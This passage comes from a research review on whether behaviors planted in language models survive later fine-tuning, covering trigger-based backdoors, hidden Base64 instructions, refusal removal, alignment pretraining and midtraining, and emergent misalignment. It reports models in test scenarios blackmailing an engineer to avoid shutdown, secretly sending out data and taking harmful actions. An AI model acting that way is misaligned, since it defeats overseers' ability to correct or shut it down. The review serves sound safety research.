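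The model may have lost the ability to decode Base64 rather than the habit of obeying, so the researchers tried a much simpler rule, never to use the word "smile". After training on 4,000 ordinary examples, the model used the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. The researchers also tested a model trained to flatter the user. It flattered in 22 of 25 replies at first and in none after brief honesty training. Training on ordinary instruction examples had nearly the same effect.

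The flattery test is small, but it is the closest of these experiments to Alder's case because flattery, like naming the company, can appear in any reply.

However, later training does not erase everything a model has recently learned. The "I HATE YOU" replication group trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers to MMLU and then gave it pirate training, and the model forgot few of the answers. They may have survived because nothing in a pirate's replies conflicts with them. A false belief about a real person also faded more slowly than the Base64 rule. It fell from 77% to 29% of answers after ordinary instruction training, but that test used a different base model.

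These losses can happen quickly enough to mislead researchers who are studying something else. The lie-detection study tested whether honesty training makes a model admit to following hidden instructions. After the training, the model admitted to it in 59% of the relevant cases, up from under 1%, but it now followed only 8% of the instructions. Most of the confessions were false, so counting them without checking whether the model still followed the instructions would have made the training look successful.

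### Full fine-tuning and LoRA as ways to install a behavior

Three sets of experiments disagree about whether a behavior lasts longer when developers install it with full fine-tuning.

The largest comparison, by the group that ran the Qwen2.5 tests, covered 15 planted behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was present, the model would, for example, speak Spanish, mention cats, insult the user or refuse to answer. After installing each behavior, the researchers trained the model on about 10 million tokens of unrelated answers. They plotted how much of the behavior remained against how much of its math score the model kept, so that a method would not look durable just because the later training was mild.

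On this measure, behaviors installed by full fine-tuning lasted clearly better than those installed with LoRA, though the gap closed as the adapter's rank rose. This makes sense at the limit, since a rank-2,048 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself. Among the more durable models, pirate training removed only about a quarter of the behavior, on average, before the math score had fallen by 10%. Durability also varied widely by behavior, with some lasting well under LoRA and others fragile even under full fine-tuning. Several of the behaviors were close variants, such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU", so the 15 are not independent tests.

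The lie-detection team found that adapter rank made no useful difference. They repeated the Base64 experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama with ranks from 8 to 256, and honesty training destroyed the behavior every time. They also tried merging a rank-16 adapter into the model's weights and then using a new adapter for the honesty training, but the rate still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%.

De la Fuente and Conmy used either LoRA or full fine-tuning to make Qwen3-32B less self-interested, then trained it on harmless general examples. The behavior survived about equally well with both methods. Most of these results come from single runs, and De la Fuente and Conmy describe them as suggestive.

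| | 15 planted behaviors | Hidden Base64 instructions | Reduced self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 8B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 32B |
| When the behavior appears | When the trigger is present | When the prompt hides an instruction | In any relevant situation |
| Later training | Another model's answers, often in pirate style | Admitting or denying factual errors | General examples |
| Installation methods compared | Full fine-tuning and LoRA at several ranks | LoRA at ranks 8 to 256 | Full fine-tuning and LoRA |
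| Which lasted longer | Full fine-tuning, then high-rank LoRA | None of them lasted | About equal |

The failure of every rank in the Base64 experiment contradicts the 15-behavior result less than it seems to. The team did not try full fine-tuning, so they did not test the main claim. They also raised the rank for the honesty training whenever they raised it for the installation. A larger adapter may have stored the rule more firmly, but it also gave the later training more capacity to overwrite it. Differences between ranks are also hard to see when almost none of the installed behavior survives. Even before the honesty training, the 8-billion-parameter model never followed more than half of the hidden instructions, so decoding and obeying them may have been near the limit of its ability.

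The learning rate could explain much of the disagreement between the other two studies. The later training in the 15-behavior comparison used LoRA at a rate of 0.001, while De la Fuente and Conmy used 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. A difference in durability might appear only at the higher rate. The text used in the later training matters too. Learning to write like a pirate from another model's examples probably changes a model more than training on answers in its usual style. These two factors can't fully explain the disagreement, because gentler training still severely eroded the self-interest behavior in some of De la Fuente and Conmy's runs, though less in a checkpoint that had also gone through midtraining.

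Noise could also easily hide a real but modest advantage for full fine-tuning in single runs of a test like de la Fuente and Conmy's. The rate of harmful actions they measure depends on when and how they test. One apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session.

The two groups do agree that a behavior installed with LoRA eroded fastest when later training continued with the same adapter. In de la Fuente and Conmy's tests, the behavior lasted better when they merged the adapter into the model and then trained either a new adapter or all the weights. One plausible reason is that an adapter can change the model in only a few directions, so further training of the same adapter has to reuse the directions that hold the behavior. Shuttleworth and colleagues' results on a sequence of six tasks also fit the view that low-rank updates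 are fragile.

On balance, the 15-behavior comparison is the best evidence because it covers the most behaviors and accounts for damage to the model. It supports an advantage for full fine-tuning when later training is aggressive and does not involve the trigger. It is much weaker evidence about a rule like Alder's, which the later examples might contradict in every reply.

### Suppressed or erased?

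A model that no longer shows a behavior in its replies may still store it in its weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", which is its ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. They call forgetting spurious when the model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

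Their main experiment used invented biographies, so they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people, then tested the copies on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the second half, so a copy could answer correctly only if it had retained them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken during the first 150 updates of training on the new people, and to 96% in copies taken at the end of that training.

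The weight changes matched this pattern. The first 150 updates moved the weights in nearly the same space of directions as the original question training, mainly undoing it. Later updates used very different directions, especially in the bottom layers. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Apart from replaying old examples, no other remedy tested passed 22%.

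Zheng and colleagues found a similar reversal in safety behavior. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test, but refused none after training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. Training on ten refusals written by the original model then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

This recovery is weaker evidence that the behavior survived without showing than the recovery in the biography experiment. Retraining on half the people could not have taught the model facts about the other half, but ten examples of refusal can teach a model to refuse. A fair test would give the same ten examples to a comparable model without safety training and see whether it learned more slowly. The problem is worse for a very simple rule. If Alder's assistant stopped naming the company and started again after a few reminders, the model might have kept the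 rule or learned it again.

A behavior that comes back without any new examples of it is much better evidence that the later training did not erase it. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, including math and code completion. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on a different one. In some runs of the "I HATE YOU" replication, the planted response nearly disappeared early in ordinary training and returned as that training continued. In others, training the model to talk like a pirate removed the response, but it came back when the researchers trained the model to stop.

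### Why the learning rate matters for erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and erasure separately. They pretrained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in several ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But when these omitted expansions appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

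The two losses depend differently on the learning rate, η. Under Adam, a common training algorithm, each update moves a weight by about η, however large or small the gradient is. If the updates keep pushing in one direction, t of them move the weight by about ηt. If they push in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of updates proportional to

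1/η for a steady push, and 1/η² for random drift

The training time needed to suppress the behavior scaled as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time needed to erase it scaled as 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore made suppression about three times faster and erasure about nine times faster. If two studies train at different learning rates until a behavior disappears, the study with the higher rate may have come much closer to erasing it, while the other only suppressed it.

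The pattern also appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before 100 updates. It recovered immediately if French returned to the training data within about the first 100 updates, but relearned French much less easily after that. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

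The replication with planted responses doesn't fit either rule neatly. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training needed more than ten times as many updates to remove the response when the learning rate was cut to a third. Suppression should have needed about three times as many and erasure about nine, so the result is closer to erasure. But the response returned when the pirate style was trained away, so at least part of it had survived. The rules may not apply here because the pirate examples never included the trigger, so their effect had to spread to prompts that did.

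### A mechanism for behaviors that return

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how training only on new material can hide what a model learned earlier and then bring it back. Their experiments concern facts, but the mechanism may be relevant to behaviors. They trained a model on two groups of invented people whose attributes came from separate lists, so the two groups shared no hometowns, for example. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly and permanently.

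The collapse happens because questions about different people look alike inside the model. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model toward the second list, and the push reaches the old questions too. In a simplified model, an old fact's internal state h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −α · δ̄

α measures how much the questions have in common, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. All the old states shift together, so the differences between them survive, but the model gives answers from the wrong list. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the common shift interferes with them, because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size and a large shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each person. Training then reverses the shift, and the old facts become accessible again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep building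 up, and these cause the lasting loss.

When Palit and colleagues raised the learning rate, the collapse deepened. They also tested OLMo 2, a pretrained one-billion-parameter model, on real facts it already knew. After training on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, the model lost many of these facts and then recovered some. After training on real products and their manufacturers, it never recovered. A product's type partly predicts its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, which shows that the model still stored them.

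This could explain why planted responses returned more often during ordinary training than during pirate training. Pirate speech is useful in every reply, so any shift toward it should last as long as the pirate training continues and reverse when later examples drop the style. Ordinary answers have less in common, so an early shift may stop being useful as the model learns the details. Nobody has yet measured whether such a shift hides planted responses, and the group that observed the returns could not predict which runs would show them.

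The return of the naming rule would be good for Alder, but a single test after the refund training would be hard to interpret. The rule could be absent then and reappear after a few hundred more refund examples, or it could remain through the refund training and disappear in the next update. Testing saved copies from several points in each round would distinguish a temporary drop from a lasting one, with little extra work because it requires no additional training.

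## Tests of lasting behavior in multi-stage training

Alder adds its naming rule in one short round of fine-tuning, but the developer of a general assistant can train a behavior at several stages. The developer can describe the behavior in documents during pretraining or midtraining, demonstrate it in SFT, or reward it in RL. If a behavior lasts longer when it is trained at one of these stages rather than another, the choice of stage may matter more than model size or the use of LoRA.

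A controlled test would introduce the same behavior at each stage, using equal amounts of data and several model sizes, and then give every model the same later training. No experiment described here does all of this. The closest evidence comes from pipelines for training aligned assistants, which behave as their developers intend. These experiments cover few model sizes and seldom include repeated runs, and their stages differ in both timing and amount of data.

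### Midtraining on a written specification

In May 2026, Li and colleagues proposed Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model the principles behind a behavior before showing it examples. The developer starts with a specification, a written account of the outlook the model should have. The model first trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and resemble ordinary pretraining text, then trains by SFT on responses that apply the specification to a range of prompts. The documents are meant to shape how the model generalizes from these responses. Alder might train its model on invented articles about why its assistant always says whom it works for, then on sample replies.

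Li and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-32B, using the philosophy of impermanence from the replay experiments as the specification. They released one model trained with both stages and another trained with SFT alone. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both models on the same general requests, with answers generated by Qwen, and tracked how often each model took harmful actions in staged scenarios. At its worst point, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of the installed effect, while the midtrained model had lost 39%.

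That difference is large by comparison with the effect of the fine-tuning method, since this behavior lasted about equally well with LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same team's tests. But each figure comes from a single run, and taking the worst point of a noisy curve tends to exaggerate the loss. The midtrained model had also seen more text about the specification, and extra SFT examples might have helped just as much. Testing that would require giving the SFT-only model the same number of additional tokens.

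The two models also differed before the later training began. In a separate evaluation, the midtrained model took harmful actions in 4.3% of cases and the SFT-only model in 12.3%. All of the improvement came from the scenario about secretly sending out data, where the midtrained model's rate was zero and the SFT-only model's was 20.0%. The midtrained model chose to kill someone more often, at 8.7% against 4.7%. Midtraining may therefore have installed part of the behavior more strongly, and a strongly installed behavior could last longer whichever training stage produced it.

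### Documents during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) started earlier in training and used much more text. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was also trained on synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and choose well. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. A third model's training text included documents in which the AI chooses badly.

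In the main test, the models chose between two actions in scenarios of this kind. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. All the models then went through the same post-training, with two passes through 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. Afterward, when the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

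The difference also persisted after training on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. None of the models drifted back toward its pretrained behavior, although Ji and colleagues' elasticity account predicts that they would. The result for the model trained on good examples is weak evidence against elasticity, because its pretraining and post-training favored similar behavior. The ordinary model is a better test, because post-training had improved its behavior and the improvement lasted.

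Volume could explain some of this persistence, because the synthetic documents contained about 5.5 billion tokens, more than all of the SFT data. But Tice and colleagues also tried adding only 500 million tokens of these documents at the end of base-model training. After post-training, this version chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on such documents throughout. The behavior can therefore persist through a later stage with eight times as much data.

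However, little of the later training targeted the behavior. Its safety examples mostly concerned users' harmful requests, whereas the documents concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues also studied only one model size and lacked the resources to repeat runs with different seeds. Their error bars reflect changes in the wording of the test prompts, not variation between training runs.

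### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI tested a subset of the same documents on a model similar in size to its o4-mini. It trained one version on documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on documents about badly behaved AI, and gave a third no document training. All three then went through SFT and RL on math, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

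On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic chat tests, both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the one trained without them. But the good and bad documents had similar effects on most of these tests, and the version trained on bad documents did better on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests of the model acting as an agent.

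OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behavior more readily in RL. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, their model trained on bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. The lasting effect may therefore be familiarity with alignment rather than the behavior the documents describe.

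The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Both teams found a lasting effect on questions closely related to the documents, and OpenAI found little or none on less related ones. Some of the failure was probably because the behavior didn't spread far, rather than because of wash-out. A model's advantage can also disappear without the model losing the behavior, if the baseline catches up. Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during OpenAI's RL.

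The teams used different amounts of text and different later training, so their results don't establish that documents have less effect on larger models. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few. O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine-mode recipe worked best at the one model size they had tuned it for, so the difference may reflect tuning rather than size. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence on whether midtraining survives post-training as mixed. It cites one study in which midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure or faced conflict after SFT.

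### When later training rewards the same behavior

Anthropic had a more favorable result with RL that pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking actions such as blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They trained the models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

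Anthropic tested persistence with four versions of a model from its smaller Haiku class. The baseline was trained only with SFT on general chat and agent tasks. The second was trained on the constitutional documents before the same SFT. The other two were also trained on the documents, followed by carefully written SFT data about either avoiding harm or the model's own values. All four then went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behavior. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, the versions that were more aligned at the start kept their lead throughout RL.

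This shows that a head start can last through RL, but that RL was also teaching the model to avoid harm. It is weaker evidence that a head start would last through a long run of RL on programming, which might reward the model for reaching a goal by any means. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a separate project, says it did not test whether its improvements would last through extensive RL on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues also have no systematic evidence on how their methods work across model sizes.

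Their SFT experiments show how much the effect of a single stage can depend on the content of its data. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of examples in which it resisted temptation reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. These tests measured whether the behavior spread to other situations, not whether it lasted through later training, but they make it harder to attribute an effect to a stage itself when it may come from the content of the data.

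### RL on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether RL itself can make good behavior harder to undo. They generated conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and education, to test 15 traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's RL data. A comparison model received the same amount of RL on the standard data alone.

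The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 outside tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests. The gains therefore seem to come from rewarding the traits rather than from the subjects of the conversations.

They then fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table compares the drop in its scores with the drop for a model that had not been through RL.

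| Evaluation | Drop without RL | Drop after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, as intended. They differed more in how far the damage spread to other subjects. A model that had only learned less from the bad examples would probably have shown a much smaller drop on HealthBench too, so the RL seems to have made emergent misalignment less severe.

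Jagadeesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say the effect needs study with more models, fine-tuning objectives and evaluations. They also note that the comparison model in this test had received no RL, unlike the one in their main experiments, so the benefit could come from a large amount of RL of any kind. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning on the model trained with standard RL would help test this possibility.

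They did use that model in a test with harmful prompts. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 with standard RL, and from 0.455 to about 0.336 with beneficial-trait RL. This is better evidence that the traits themselves matter, but a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the test doesn't show that the traits would survive later training.

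Tice and colleagues ran a similar test on their pretrained models and found no such protection. They fine-tuned each one with rank-32 LoRA on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned. The models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI were not consistently more resistant. Training good behavior with RL may protect a model better than pretraining it on descriptions of that behavior, but the two teams also used different models and amounts of training, so the training stage is only one possible reason for the different results.

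### How much changes after SFT

RL could also erase or replace what a model learned in SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026) reported that this mostly did not happen in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran SFT on pretraining-only versions of both models, using Gemini's usual data, and compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages.

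The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores on tests covering ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, cheating on a programming task, and responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The pattern appeared in both Pro and Flash. The researchers had not expected this and warn against assuming that it applies to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

The simplest explanation is that behaviors present after SFT lasted through RL, but the comparison shows only the models' final behavior. RL could have weakened a behavior early on and restored it later, and ruling that out would require testing copies saved during RL. Some behaviors could also come from pretraining and appear only once SFT has taught the model to act as an assistant.

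By contrast, alignment scores on most chat tests rose during RL in OpenAI's midtraining experiment. The models had no safety training, so they may have had more left to learn after SFT than Gemini did. How much a later stage changes a model's behavior probably depends on what the model learned in earlier stages.

Developers who know that a trait comes from SFT may still struggle to remove it because they can't find the examples responsible. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, reports that deleting SFT examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario.

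### Decisions that resist new instructions

Persistent behavior is a problem when the new instructions are legitimate. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, studied this in content moderation, where a company may want a policy stricter or more permissive than the model's default behavior. They asked two instruction-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. They then gave each model a policy that conflicted with some of its decisions and counted how often it changed those decisions.

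In one version, the policy appeared only in the prompt. In the other, the researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on up to 1,500 examples labeled according to the policy. The table gives the share of conflicting decisions that changed.

| Model and content | Policy | Changed by prompt | Changed by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | Permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama, health claims | Strict | 10.2% | 45.2% |
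| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama, hate speech | Strict | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral, health claims | Permissive | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral, health claims | Strict | 67.4% | 49.5% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Strict | 58.1% | 11.6% |

LoRA changed more decisions than the prompt in only two of the eight cases. Three of the four health results are hard to interpret because the researchers had only 515 or 527 training examples. For the permissive policy, most of those examples were also labeled for removal, which taught the models the opposite of what the test measured.

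The measure also counts some correct decisions as resistance. Under the strict policy on hate speech, Llama had 127 conflicting decisions. The reported rates imply that 99 of them concerned posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, which the policy's training labels said to allow. The prompt made Llama remove 37 of these posts, and LoRA made it remove 5. Of the 28 posts that the labels said to remove, the prompt made it remove 24 and LoRA 22. By the policy's labels, the LoRA model was right on 116 of the 127 posts and the prompted model on 86, although LoRA looks much worse in the table.

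Some of the resistance was real. When prompted to remove any health claim without clear mainstream support, Llama removed only 17.2% of the false claims it had previously allowed. It also still removed about a third of the offensive posts that it had previously removed but the permissive policy allowed. The model was often confident in the decisions it kept, so not all of them were borderline.

Barreto and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much the LoRA examples had influenced each decision. In six of the eight cases, this estimate separated changed decisions from unchanged ones well, with lower influence on the unchanged ones. The new training may not have reached some of the unchanged decisions. The adapters covered only the attention layers and were trained with a single learning rate, which could have limited what they learned.

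The researchers did not try full fine-tuning, which they note might override decisions that LoRA left in place. They tested only instruction-trained models, so they can't tell whether the decisions that LoRA didn't change came from instruction training or from pretraining. They plan to repeat the experiment on base models to find out.
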